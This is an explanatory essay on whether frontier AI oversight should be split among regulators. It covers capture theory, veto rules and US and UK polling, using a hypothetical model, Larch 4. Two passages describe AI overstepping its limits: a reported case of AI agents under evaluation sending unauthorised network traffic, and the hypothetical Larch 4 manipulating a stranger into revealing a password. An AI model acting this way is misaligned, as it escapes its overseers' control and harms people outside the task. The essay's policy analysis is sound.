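# One regulator or many for frontier AI: shared oversight, gaps in responsibility and the risk of capture

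## What overseeing frontier AI involves, and how the work can be shared

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Overseeing it means checking from outside whether these companies develop and release their models safely, and making them change what they do when they don't. A government can give this work to one regulator, spread it over several, or leave some of it to private organisations. Many people think spreading it is safer, because a company that wins over one watchdog still has to deal with the others. How far this is true depends on each watchdog's powers and how those powers fit together.

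To illustrate the terms, suppose a company called Larch wants to release Larch 4, a model that can work unattended on a customer's computer for days. Three public bodies in Larch's home country take an interest in the release: a safety institute, a cybersecurity agency and a consumer authority.

### The functions of oversight

Two American legal scholars, Camacho and Glicksman (2013), in *Functional Government in 3-D*, use the word "function" for the kind of work an agency does, such as monitoring or enforcement, as distinct from the subject it works on. For frontier AI, seven functions are worth telling apart:

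- Setting standards, which means deciding what counts as safe enough. A standard for Larch 4 might require the model to refuse to help anyone break into a hospital's computers, and name the test that would show it.
- Getting access to models and records. This can mean using the model before release, reading the logs of internal tests, or placing staff inside the company.
- Testing. The company can do this itself, and so can an independent firm, a national authority or a standards body. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) has a separate code for each of these in its comparison of national rules.
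- Receiving incident reports, when a model does harm or gets past the limits its makers set.
- Ordering a stop, whether to training, to a release or to a model already in use.
- Punishing, usually with fines.
- Hearing complaints from customers, from outsiders whom the model has harmed, and from employees who think their company is hiding something.

A body may hold some of these functions and lack the rest. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues observe in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that outsiders to most frontier laboratories can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Under the European Union's AI Act, however, authorities can require a company to withdraw or recall a model, attach warnings to it and fine the company, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). When a power applies also matters. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the possibility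 that governments will one day require approval before a large training run begins, which would let them stop a model much earlier than a recall does.

Access is of little use without the skill to interpret what it reveals. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from AI agents under evaluation, but according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, they did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

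### One body or many, function by function

Whether to use one body or several is a separate decision for each function, and a single law can assign some functions to one body and others to several. In the United States, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) alone sets national limits on air pollution. The states write most of the plans for meeting those limits, and both levels of government can enforce the plans.

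Camacho and Glicksman insist that the right choice depends on the context, but their preliminary view is that the case for centralizing is most persuasive for certain kinds of research, for distributing information and for funding, while the case for several bodies is usually strongest for carrying out and enforcing rules. For Larch 4, this might mean that one office receives all incident reports, so that it can spot patterns across companies, and that more than one body has the power to order a stop.

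The number of bodies is also separate from whether their work overlaps and whether they coordinate. In 2012 President Obama proposed merging six business and trade agencies into one department to reduce duplication and improve coordination. Camacho and Glicksman point out that the new department would have had four divisions whose responsibilities still seemed to overlap. Separate agencies need not overlap at all, because Camacho and Glicksman count two bodies as overlapping only where they share both a subject and a function. If the safety institute tests Larch 4 for hacking ability and the cybersecurity agency fines companies whose models hack, the two share a subject but not a function, so their work does not overlap.

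*Centralized oversight* means that one body holds the main powers to set rules, inspect and enforce. Centralization is a matter of degree. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020), a paper about international institutions, places world trade, under the World Trade Organization, near the centralized end and environmental treaties well towards the decentralized end.

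*Polycentric oversight* means that several partly independent bodies oversee the same activity and take account of each other. The political scientist Vincent Ostrom, with Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, gave the term its classic definition in 1961, in work on metropolitan government. *Polycentrism* quotes that definition, which describes many formally independent centres of decision-making that take each other into account as they compete, make agreements, or use a central mechanism to settle conflicts. Three regulators that ignore one another are therefore not a polycentric system. A polycentric system may still work badly, and McGinnis, a later scholar in the same tradition, proposes leaving orderly results out of the definition because nobody can assume them in advance.

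### Ways in which several bodies can be related

"Several bodies" can describe arrangements with opposite effects. Suppose the safety institute, the cybersecurity agency and the consumer authority each review the whole of Larch 4.

Under an *any-one-can-stop rule*, any of the three bodies can block the release alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where the launch team asks every station in turn and a single "no-go" halts the launch. To release a dangerous model, Larch would have to persuade or mislead all three.

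Under an *all-must-agree rule*, the release stops only if all three bodies agree to stop it, so Larch needs to win over only one of them. Adding a body therefore makes the company's task easier. The usual intuition that there is safety in numbers depends on the any-one-can-stop rule.

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analyse both rules, along with committees that require some number of votes in between. They write about organisations that accept or reject projects, and their concern is honest error, with no bribery or pressure in the model. A little arithmetic shows the trade-off they describe. Say that each body, judging independently, misses the danger in one dangerous model out of five. If any one can stop the release, the model gets through only when all three miss the danger, which happens once in 125 cases. If all must agree, it gets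 through whenever at least one misses it, which happens in 61 cases out of 125. Safe models fare the other way round. If each body wrongly objects to one safe model in ten, the any-one-can-stop rule blocks about 27 per cent of safe models and the all-must-agree rule one in a thousand. (Sah and Stiglitz use the word "decentralised" for the organisation that accepts a project as soon as one member approves it, which is the lax rule. A reader who meets the word elsewhere should check which rule the writer has in mind.)

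In *divided oversight*, each body is responsible for a different part of the activity. The cybersecurity agency examines whether Larch 4 can break into computers, the safety institute examines whether it can help to make weapons, and the consumer authority examines whether Larch describes the model honestly to buyers. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) distinguishes this from giving several agencies the same or similar functions. It opens with President Obama's joke that the Interior Department was in charge of salmon in fresh water and the Commerce Department was in charge of them in salt water.

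Dividing oversight by type of danger brings specialised knowledge to each part. It protects less against capture than the number of regulators suggests, because each danger still has only one regulator to capture. It can also leave a *responsibility gap*, a harm that no regulator has a duty to act on, or that each can say is another's responsibility. For example, if Larch 4 talks a stranger into revealing a password while running errands for a customer, a consumer regulator could say that the stranger is not a buyer, a cybersecurity regulator that the model has not technically broken into anything, and a weapons regulator that no weapon is involved.

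A company may also be able to choose its overseer, a practice called *regulatory arbitrage*. Larch might register its model as a security product because the cybersecurity agency asks fewer questions. When companies can do this, three bodies protect the public about as well as the most lenient of them does. The standard example is American banking before 2010. Glicksman (2020) recounts in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* that legislators and financial experts concluded that overlapping authority had let banks play regulators off against each other and had set off a race to the bottom among the regulators.

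Finally, one body can serve as a *backstop* to another, with the duty and power to act if the other does not. The consumer authority might have no role in the release of Larch 4 unless the safety institute failed to decide within 60 days, in which case the authority would have to decide instead. American air pollution law has a similar arrangement. California can ask the EPA for permission to set stricter car emission standards than the federal ones, and other states can adopt California's. Camacho and Glicksman regard this as a safety net for when the federal government is unwilling to act. They also describe its weakness in *A Better Approach to Factoring Federalism Considerations into Regulatory Strategies*, noting that the Trump administration revoked California's authority over greenhouse gases from vehicles. A backstop that needs permission from the body it backs up may be unavailable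 when it is needed.

Real oversight systems mix these arrangements. For example, the same three bodies could divide the testing, share one office for incident reports and each have the power to order a stop.

### What counts as capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define regulatory capture as the repeated turning of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the companies it covers, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Poor regulation alone doesn't meet this definition, though people often call it capture. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others can challenge, show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interests, and show that the industry's deliberate actions explain a good part of that shift.

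The public interest is the hardest of these to define. Carpenter suggests in an article for the website ProMarket that one can start from the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, and ask whether policy has departed from them.

Requiring evidence of intent and action rules out much of the evidence commonly cited for capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a lawyer, advised a railway president against seeking the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission, predicting that it would come to take the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected.

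Suppose the safety institute clears Larch 4 and the model then does serious harm. This would be capture if Larch had repeatedly worked to shorten the tests, against the purpose of the law, and had succeeded. It would not be capture if the institute was underfunded and had only two testers and nine days, if its staff incompetently ran the wrong tests, or if they saw the danger and judged in good faith that the benefits outweighed it, even though Larch profits in each case. The right remedy depends on the cause. A second regulator is a plausible remedy for capture but a poor one for underfunding, particularly if both regulators draw on the same budget. Carpenter and Moss concede that their standard may miss some real cases of capture, but they think false alarms are currently the more common mistake.

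Capture also comes in degrees. Under *weak* capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under *strong* capture, the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new system. If Larch gets testing cut from eight weeks to three, and three weeks still catch some dangerous models, the capture is weak. Older theories described companies using regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss add *corrosive* capture, in which companies get rules or enforcement loosened. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts on American AI policy, who worried mainly about absent or weak regulation, or regulation that over-emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

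The routes to capture are familiar from other industries:

- Money: companies contribute to the campaigns of politicians who write the regulator's law or set its budget.
- Jobs: officials who hope to work for the industry later have a reason not to offend it now.
- Information: a regulator that cannot run its own tests relies on what the company chooses to show it.
- Shared outlook: after long contact with the industry, officials begin to think as it does and find other approaches hard to imagine.

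Carpenter and Moss also mention threats, because a regulator may give in for fear of a lawsuit or political retaliation. They apply the same standard to a claim that a regulator has come to share the companies' outlook as to any other charge of capture. It counts as capture only if the companies set out to create that outlook for their own benefit and the public lost by it.

### The intuition as a set of claims

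The intuition that several oversight bodies are safer than one includes at least three testable claims: that several bodies are harder to capture, that they catch more errors, and that people see their decisions as more legitimate.

The main argument for dividing oversight to reduce capture is that, as *From Firms to Computation* (2025) argues, scattered veto points make central manipulation more expensive. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a central AI regulator would face pressure not only from AI companies but also from schools, lawyers, healthcare providers and media firms, which all have something to lose from AI. However, Cihon and colleagues note that although a single institution gives lobbyists one place to go, powerful actors are also the ones who can afford to send people to every forum. Dividing oversight does not reduce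 capture if, with the same industry and legal powers, companies get their way as often from several bodies as from one.

Testing whether many bodies catch more errors requires counting both the dangerous models that overseers let through and the safe ones they held up. The arithmetic above also depends on the three bodies making errors independently. If all three rely on the same test results from Larch, they will tend to miss the same things.

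Legitimacy means that the people affected by a decision accept it as properly made. Camacho and Glicksman connect it with chances to take part and with a belief that the decision-makers are honest, unbiased and competent. Having more bodies may give people more places to be heard, or may just confuse them about where to go. Surveys can partly measure legitimacy, though what people say they would accept may differ from what they accept when a decision goes against them.

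The opposing worry is that when many bodies share oversight, nobody is in charge. Rosenbacke and colleagues say this is already true of frontier AI, where companies, investors and governments are arranged so that no one is in a position to say no. Camacho and Glicksman report a similar argument from the legal scholar William Buzbee that regulators who share a problem may each assume or hope that another is dealing with it, especially when the problem is large, information about it is hard to gather and solving it brings little credit. This worry can also be tested, by checking whether overseers act later or less often as their number grows, and whether people who complain get an answer or a referral. After an accident with Larch 4, the safety institute might see a security matter, the cybersecurity agency a consumer matter, and the consumer authority a fault in the model's design, so each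 would have a plausible reason to wait for another to act.

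## What the public says it wants: surveys and deliberations

Large majorities of Americans and Britons tell pollsters that somebody outside the AI companies should check what the companies do. It is much less clear whether they would prefer one regulator or several. Pollsters have mostly asked whether oversight matters, which institutions people trust and what powers a regulator should have. None of the questions described below offers a choice between one strong regulator and three that can each block a release, so the answers bear only indirectly on the intuition that several regulators are safer than one.

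### RAND's survey of Americans

The survey that comes closest is from RAND, an American research institute. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports the answers of 2,000 US adults interviewed through RAND's American Life Panel in March and April 2025. The researchers weighted the answers to match the adult population by age, sex, ethnicity, education and income.

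One question was how important it is that the most capable AI systems, those that match or exceed human abilities, "be monitored for safety and overseen by a responsible entity", such as the US government or a non-profit. On a scale up to 10, 78 per cent of respondents answered 6 or higher, and 48 per cent answered 10. This is strong support for oversight of some kind, but it was easy to give because the question included no downsides and the "responsible entity" could be almost anyone.

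The next question was about increasingly capable systems: "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could pick one answer from the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above". The most common answer was "none of the above". Of those who named an institution, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

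Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as no opinion. For many respondents it probably was, but people who distrust every institution on the list would choose the same answer, and there is no way to tell the two groups apart from their responses. The majority for partnerships also excludes everyone who chose "none of the above", so it may not be a majority of Americans.

A bigger difficulty is that the question is about who should "operate" advanced AI, whereas oversight means checking the people who operate it. Sargent and colleagues chose this wording deliberately, because they thought the public would find it easier to think about than governance structures, and because many proposals would restrict who may run the strongest models. But a respondent who wants Larch, the imaginary company of the previous section, to keep running Larch 4 under a strict inspector would find "private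 firms" the closest answer, and would then look like a supporter of self-regulation.

Sargent and colleagues also examined which respondents preferred which institution, using "none of the above" as the baseline. For each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring, the odds of choosing a multinational partnership rose by about 23 per cent and the odds of choosing the US government by about 12 per cent. The odds of choosing a public-private partnership hardly changed. The people who care most about oversight therefore lean towards an international body and their own government, and do not seem to favour partnerships as such.

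### A choice experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between imaginary packages whose features vary at random. Researchers can work out from these choices how much each feature matters to respondents without having to ask them.

In December 2025 a polling company asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to compare pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either innovation or people's safety against AI harms, was developed by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. A respondent might have to choose, for example, between national safety rules from technology firms and international innovation rules from governments. Each respondent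 compared nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

Because the features were assigned at random, safety and innovation proposals were alike on average in everything but purpose. People chose safety proposals roughly 56 per cent of the time and innovation proposals 44 per cent, so purpose made a difference of about 12 percentage points. The preferences for government over technology firms and for international over national rules were smaller, at around 3 points each. In a sample of this size, a 3-point difference can be statistically reliable and still matter little to most people.

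The smaller preferences also varied by country:

- In China, respondents preferred national regulation, and their preference for safety was too weak to rule out chance.
- In the United States, respondents had no clear preference between national and international regulation, though they did prefer government to technology firms.
- In Brazil, respondents slightly preferred technology firms to government.
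- In India and South Africa, respondents had no significant preference between the two.

Another reason for caution about the preference for government is that it grew during the survey. Lundgren and Tallberg showed the three topics in random order, and the preference was about 4 points stronger on the second topic people saw than on the first, and about 3 points stronger on the third. Since the average over all three is only about 3 points, the preference was probably close to zero when people started. It may have grown because they thought harder about the question, or because they settled into a habit of answering. Inattention is a smaller worry. About 39 per cent of respondents failed a rather demanding attention check, but the results for those who passed were much the same.

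Lundgren and Tallberg interpret their findings as a public preference for safety, public authority and international governance, and say that the current American approach fits this preference worst. Their data support the preference for safety most firmly. They have no data on how many regulators the public wants, because "government authorities" could mean one ministry or ten agencies, and international rules could come from a single world body or a loose network.

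### Independence and the power to stop a product

British polling has covered in more detail the powers that people want a regulator to have. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, ran a survey with the Alan Turing Institute in November 2024. The sample was 3,513 UK residents, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025). NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* describes the survey panel as probability-based, meaning that its members were recruited at random and did not volunteer.

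In the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), 88 per cent of respondents thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just private companies, should have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. Asked who should be most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely, 58 per cent named an independent regulator and 58 per cent named the companies that develop it. (These figures total more than 100, so respondents could evidently give more than one answer.) Respondents aged 18 to 44 leaned towards the companies, and those over 55 towards a regulator.

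The Ada Lovelace Institute takes this as support for a "multi-stakeholder approach". That is fair, but the company's job is to build its model carefully and the regulator's is to check it, so only the regulator is a watchdog.

In late 2025 the institute polled another 1,928 UK adults, on regulation alone. The best-known result appears in two versions. In *Great (public) expectations*, Parker (2025), an associate director of the institute, reports that 89 per cent said it was important that AI "is regulated independently". CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* gives the same 89 per cent as support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. The difference matters for the question of one body or many, because five agencies could all regulate AI independently, while "an independent regulator" suggests a single body. Parker's version is probably closer to what respondents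 saw, since it includes a scale of importance on which 1 per cent chose "not at all".

The poll covered enforcement powers separately and found solid support for them. According to Parker, 89 per cent of respondents wanted the government or regulators to be able to halt the use and distribution of tools found to cause harm, and 82 per cent supported mandatory safety testing. Eighty-four per cent were concerned that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's when regulating AI. Those respondents are worried about something very like capture, and they probably want the regulator to be independent of ministers as well as of companies.

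American answers look similar. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. It found that 89 per cent supported independent third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80 per cent supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk. Together, these proposals would involve at least two bodies, an outside reviewer and a government with the power to block a release. None of the surveys comes much closer to showing public support for shared oversight. But respondents judged the two proposals separately and did not say whether the reviewer should be able to stop a release that the government wants to allow.

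Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and an AI company disagree about safety. Forty-nine per cent chose the government, 16 per cent chose the companies, and 35 per cent were not sure. Wanting somebody to have the final say is compatible with having several reviewers, but less compatible with having several regulators with equal authority.

The format of a question can change these figures a lot. A YouGov poll on preventing "rogue AI" found that 61 per cent of Britons wanted stricter government regulation of testing and 42 per cent wanted independent audits before deployment. The audit figure is less than half of Verasight's for a similar idea. Britons and Americans may differ, but YouGov's respondents also seem to have picked from a list of measures, and people who do that leave out measures they would support if asked about each one separately.

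### Whom people trust

Fathom, an American non-profit, has asked about trust more regularly than most. Its *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports how much 2,036 people, interviewed between 28 August and 4 September 2025, trusted various groups "to ensure that AI is developed with proper guardrails". Its *AI Governance* gives figures from a further survey in spring 2026.

| Group | Trust, 2025 | Trust, 2026 |
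|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 56% | 71% |
| Technology companies | 50% | 61% |
| Federal agencies | 42% | 51% |
| Elected officials | 35% | 37% |

Respondents trusted independent experts most in both years. They trusted technology companies more than federal agencies, which suggests that American opinion is not simply hostile to the industry. Trust in three of the four groups rose by 9 points or more within months, though a change in how the survey was run may explain part of the rise.

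The full label in 2025 was "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest", which is a very attractive description. Unlike federal agencies, such experts are not an institution with a budget, legal powers and a record of unpopular decisions. Fathom also has an interest in the result, because it promotes *independent verifiers*, private organisations that check AI developers' safety claims, usually under a government licence or designation. Its *Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs)* presents the polling as growing support for them. Fathom says that philanthropists fund it and that it takes no money from corporations. Somebody who trusts experts to set guardrails might still object to a private company that certifies AI models for a fee.

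In the 2025 results, only 43 per cent of respondents were confident that government and technology companies could work together on guardrails, and 47 per cent were not. A few months earlier, RAND's respondents had looked favourably on public-private partnerships, but they were picking the best of several options, not judging whether a particular one would work. Still, if people thought that combining the two institutions made up for the faults of each, one would expect more of them to have confidence in the combination than the 50 per cent who trusted the companies by themselves.

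Gallup found that 54 per cent of US adults think the government should make rules for private AI companies, and that a similar share think companies should work together on a common set of rules. Gallup calls this "robust support for shared governance", where the sharing is again between the regulator and the companies it regulates.

Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* reviews surveys and concludes that people in the US and UK trust neither technology companies nor governments to implement regulation effectively on their own. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* likewise reports "low to middling" trust in the companies and often not much more in governments. But when the Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in a range of countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, the majority did in most places, including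 89 per cent of adults in India. In Greece only 22 per cent did, and Americans were almost evenly divided. An argument for several regulators based on distrust of government would therefore be more persuasive in Greece than in India.

### When the question names a cost

People readily agree to proposals that seem to have no downsides, so Fathom's 2026 survey stated downsides for some of its proposals. Most of the support remained. Fathom reports that 86 per cent still thought it important to have trustworthy, verified AI "even if it slows innovation".

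Support for sharing authority with other countries was less firm. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reports that support for international cooperation fell from 47 to 34 per cent once respondents were told that the United States would have to cede control. A Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 found that 51 per cent favoured coordinating with other countries on AI and 49 per cent favoured acting independently. RAND's respondents could choose a multinational partnership without being told that it might overrule their own government, and some might have chosen differently if they had known.

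In another Fathom question, respondents preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to the companies, by 53 to 35. A single regulator that consulted the public would also count as sharing on this wording, so the result doesn't favour several regulators over one.

Deliberations try to address the problem by giving people information and time before they answer. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland gave 3,610 registered voters detailed briefings on AI proposals. Experts on both sides had reviewed the arguments for and against each one. One proposal was an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. The method suits questions about institutions, which few people have thought about before, but this proposal was for one agency where none exists.

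Britain has also tried a smaller format, the People's Panel on AI. A paper from the AI Fringe (2023), a set of events held around the British government's AI Safety Summit, has a section on the panel alongside sections on academia, industry and civil society. It was meant to present these perspectives to policymakers, expressly without deciding between them. A panel of this kind is good for finding out what concerns people raise when they have time to talk, but it is too small to show how many others share them. It would test the intuition about several regulators only if the organisers showed it rival designs.

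### From distrust to several regulators

The surveys show that people in Britain and the United States want oversight that is independent of the companies, and want somebody to have the power to stop a dangerous product. Many doubt that either the companies or the government can be left to manage AI alone.

The evidence does not show that the public wants several regulators. The partnerships in RAND's survey are the results most likely to be misread that way. Sargent and colleagues describe a multinational arrangement along the lines of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, and a public-private one in which companies, universities and public laboratories run powerful models together. Each has many members but is a single institution, so a company that won over its leadership would not face another regulator. If every member had to agree, winning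 over one would be enough to block a decision, and in a public-private partnership the company might itself be a member.

Support for "an independent regulator" does not show that the public wants a single regulator either. People naturally say "a regulator" when they mean regulation, and hardly any respondents can have been thinking about the number of agencies. The *UK AI Compass* reports that 78 per cent of UK adults would give real powers over AI safety to the AI Security Institute or a body like it. Likewise, they were endorsing a stronger version of a body that Britain already has, and were not offered the option of a second body alongside it.

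Many people may have no view yet. When Verasight asked whether respondents trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a particular model, 56 per cent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Presumably even more would have no opinion about overlapping jurisdictions.

A better and fairly cheap test would be to add a feature to a conjoint experiment like Lundgren and Tallberg's. Each proposal could have one regulator, three that could each block a release, three that must all agree to block it, or three with separate subjects. Other features could describe drawbacks, such as a longer wait for useful products, a higher cost to taxpayers or a greater chance of having a complaint passed between offices. If people still chose three regulators when a single one was quicker and easier to reach, that would be good evidence that they value the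 extra protection. They might equally care about regulators' independence and power to stop a release, and not mind much how many regulators there are.

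## Theory: what it costs to win over one regulator or several

Whether a second regulator adds protection depends partly on how much a company would have to spend to influence each one. Since the 1970s, economists have built models in which a company buys influence whenever a lax decision is worth more to it than the influence costs. This spending can include campaign donations and jobs for departing officials as well as bribes.

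### Why industry is the better organised side

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for the industry's benefit. His explanation starts with who finds it worthwhile to take part in politics. Suppose that Larch gains $100 million if the safety institute cuts its tests of Larch 4 from eight weeks to three, and that the cut costs 100 million people an average of $2 each in expected harm. The public loses twice as much as Larch gains, but few people will spend an evening reading about test schedules to save $2, while Larch can afford a department of lobbyists.

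Politicians face the same imbalance. Stigler points out that a party needs votes and resources, and that a representative who refuses favours to ten industries will face an opponent funded by all ten. The people who mildly oppose each favour will not make up for that.

Companies also have to organise among themselves, because each would like the others to pay for lobbying that benefits them all. ProMarket (2021) credits the economist Mancur Olson with the idea that small groups solve this problem more easily. Frontier AI has only a handful of large companies, so they should find it easy to organise.

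Stigler cites lorry weight limits from the early 1930s, when lorries were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a lorry to carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the states, limits tended to be looser where more farms had lorries, so a second organised group could counter the railways' influence. Stigler's data on which occupations obtained licensing laws, and when, are much weaker, as more than half of the effects he estimated were not statistically significant.

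A later appraisal in ProMarket lists Stigler's most famous sentence as his article's first weakness, because it overclaims. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version, in which rules that do some good can still favour large companies. For example, an established firm can more easily afford to prove that a new drug is safe and effective than a small firm can.

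In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and expects big technology companies to shape any rules written specially for them. He would rely on general law, such as liability for harm, and make few new rules for AI. His argument therefore does little to settle whether one AI regulator is better than several. Stigler's argument explains why Larch would try to influence a regulator and why few people would resist, but it does little to settle that question either. Comparing one regulator with two requires a closer look at what a regulator can offer a company.

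### Paying a regulator to keep quiet

Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, treat capture as a trade in information. (The journal version followed in 1991.) Their model has a firm, a regulatory agency and Congress. The firm knows whether its costs are low or high, and Congress doesn't. A firm with low costs can therefore claim that they are high and keep the difference. The model then works as follows:

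1. The agency investigates. Sometimes it finds proof that the firm's costs are low, and sometimes it finds nothing.
2. The agency cannot forge proof, but it can hide what it has found and report that the search failed.
3. The firm will pay for this silence, up to the amount that the proof would cost it.
4. Congress can outbid the firm by rewarding the agency whenever it hands over proof.
5. Because rewards cost taxpayers money, Congress also reduces what the firm can gain from silence. It offers a firm with apparently high costs a contract that leaves less profit for a low-cost firm in disguise, even though this contract gives firms less reason to cut costs.

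What the firm spends is worth less to the agency than it costs the firm, since both sides risk prosecution and an official would usually prefer cash to dinners. If a benefit worth $1 to the agency costs the firm $1.50, a firm with a secret worth $90 million to it can give the agency at most $60 million in benefits. Congress must offer at least that much to keep the agency honest.

For Larch 4, the proof would be a test showing that the model can break into a hospital's computers. The safety institute could pass this on or report that its tests were inconclusive. The legislature could reward the institute for finding dangers, or it could make the outcome depend less on the institute's report, for example by requiring every model above a certain size to wait eight weeks and run with fixed safeguards. Larch would then gain less from the institute's silence, but safe models would have to wait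 as well.

In this model, the firm never pays a bribe if Congress sets the agency's rewards correctly. But the public still has to fund those rewards, and the rules are cruder than they would be without the threat of capture. A shortage of proven bribery cases is therefore weak evidence that the threat does no harm.

Laffont and Tirole also find that a group has more power when it wants information hidden, because hiding information is the only thing the agency can do for it. This favours a company with a dangerous AI model over the people the model might hurt, who want the evidence published. Rival pressure groups may not cancel each other out. In one version of Laffont and Tirole's model, environmentalists want less production because it pollutes, and Congress sets lower production when it is badly informed. The firm and the environmentalists then both benefit from the agency's silence.

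The model assumes that Congress always tries to serve the public, which Laffont and Tirole call an oversimplification, since companies lobby legislators too. It also assumes that regulators receive a payment for each danger they find. Few real regulators do, so "reward" has to cover things like promotion, reputation and next year's budget.

### Dividing the evidence between two regulators

In 1999 Laffont and David Martimort used this approach to show how separating regulators can make capture harder. *Multiregulation and Development* (Laffont, 2000) summarises the argument and includes a simpler version, written with Mathieu Meleu. In that version, the government has two ways of investigating a firm and can give both to one regulator or one each to two regulators.

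Suppose Larch 4 is dangerous, hiding this is worth 100 to Larch, and a regulator receives the full value of anything Larch pays it. Two independent tests each detect the danger half the time.

If the safety institute runs both tests, it finds evidence in three cases out of four. In each of those cases, it could sell its silence for 100, so the government has to offer 100 for the evidence. On average this costs the government 75.

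Now suppose the institute runs one test and the cybersecurity agency runs the other. When the institute finds evidence, it does not know whether the agency has found some too. If the agency has, and reports it, Larch has no reason to pay the institute to keep quiet. The institute's silence is therefore valuable only when it alone has evidence, which happens in one case out of four, and the same is true of the agency. The government can therefore pay the reward of 100 only to a body that reports a danger the other has not reported, at an average cost of 50. This reward also gives each body a reason to report its evidence if it suspects that the other is keeping quiet.

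The whole saving comes from the cases in which both bodies hold the evidence. If their tests always gave the same result, neither body could sell its silence, and the government would not need to pay them to be honest. Having both bodies look at the same evidence therefore helps prevent capture. It helps less against honest mistakes, which they are more likely to catch if they look in different places.

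This argument gives weaker support to *divided oversight*. According to *The Regulation of Interdependent Markets*, the 1999 article assigns different aspects of a firm's performance to different regulators, so that each has less discretion. That works if the aspects bear on the same decision and Larch needs both regulators to keep quiet. But if Larch 4 is dangerous only as a hacking tool, and only the cybersecurity agency looks for hacking, Larch can still hide the danger by winning over that agency alone.

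Laffont says the major weakness of such arguments is the assumption that the regulators do not collude with each other. If the institute and the agency compare results before deciding whether to deal with Larch, they can sell their silence together, and the average cost of keeping them honest rises back to 75. He also warns that regulators who supervise each other can easily trade favours.

This is a problem for *polycentric oversight*, in which the bodies are supposed to take account of each other. They need to share warnings so that no problem goes unaddressed, but the saving depends on each acting without knowing what the other has found. To avoid this conflict, each body could file its findings separately before sharing them.

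A second regulator also costs money, and Laffont cites an argument that specialised regulators are easier to influence. He reaches no general verdict on capture, and quotes the economists Bardhan and Mookherjee, who call simple generalisations about it "hazardous on the basis of theory alone".

Governments may have separated regulators partly for these reasons. In 1914 the United States created the Federal Trade Commission, whose work on competition law closely overlapped with the Department of Justice's. The official reason was that the department had too much to do. Aubert and Laffont (2000), in *Multiregulation in developing countries*, argue that a new office inside the department would have solved that problem, and suggest that Congress wanted a rival to limit the department's discretion. Their reading of the motive is plausible, but it doesn't show that the rivalry worked.

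Oversight can also be split by time. Hiriart, Martimort and Pouyet (2010), in *The Public Management of Risk*, find that for risky activities it helps to have one body monitor a company before an accident and another investigate afterwards. Under this split, the people who approved Larch 4 would not decide whether they had missed something.

### When officials charge for permission

Shleifer and Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, start from a different problem, officials who demand bribes for permits. They conclude that corruption is very high where a weak government does not control its agencies. A business there may need permits from several independent offices, and each office charges as much as it can, ignoring the customers it drives away from the others.

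Suppose 100 businesses would pay different amounts, from 1 to 100, for a full set of permits. A single ministry that controlled every permit would make the most money by charging about 50, and about 50 businesses would pay. Two independent offices would end up charging about 33 each. The total price would rise to about 67, only a third would pay, and the two offices together would collect less than the ministry.

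The opposite happens when several offices issue the same permit and a business needs it from only one. An applicant who is asked for a bribe can go to another office, so competition pushes the bribe towards zero. Shleifer and Vishny give the example of an American applying for a passport.

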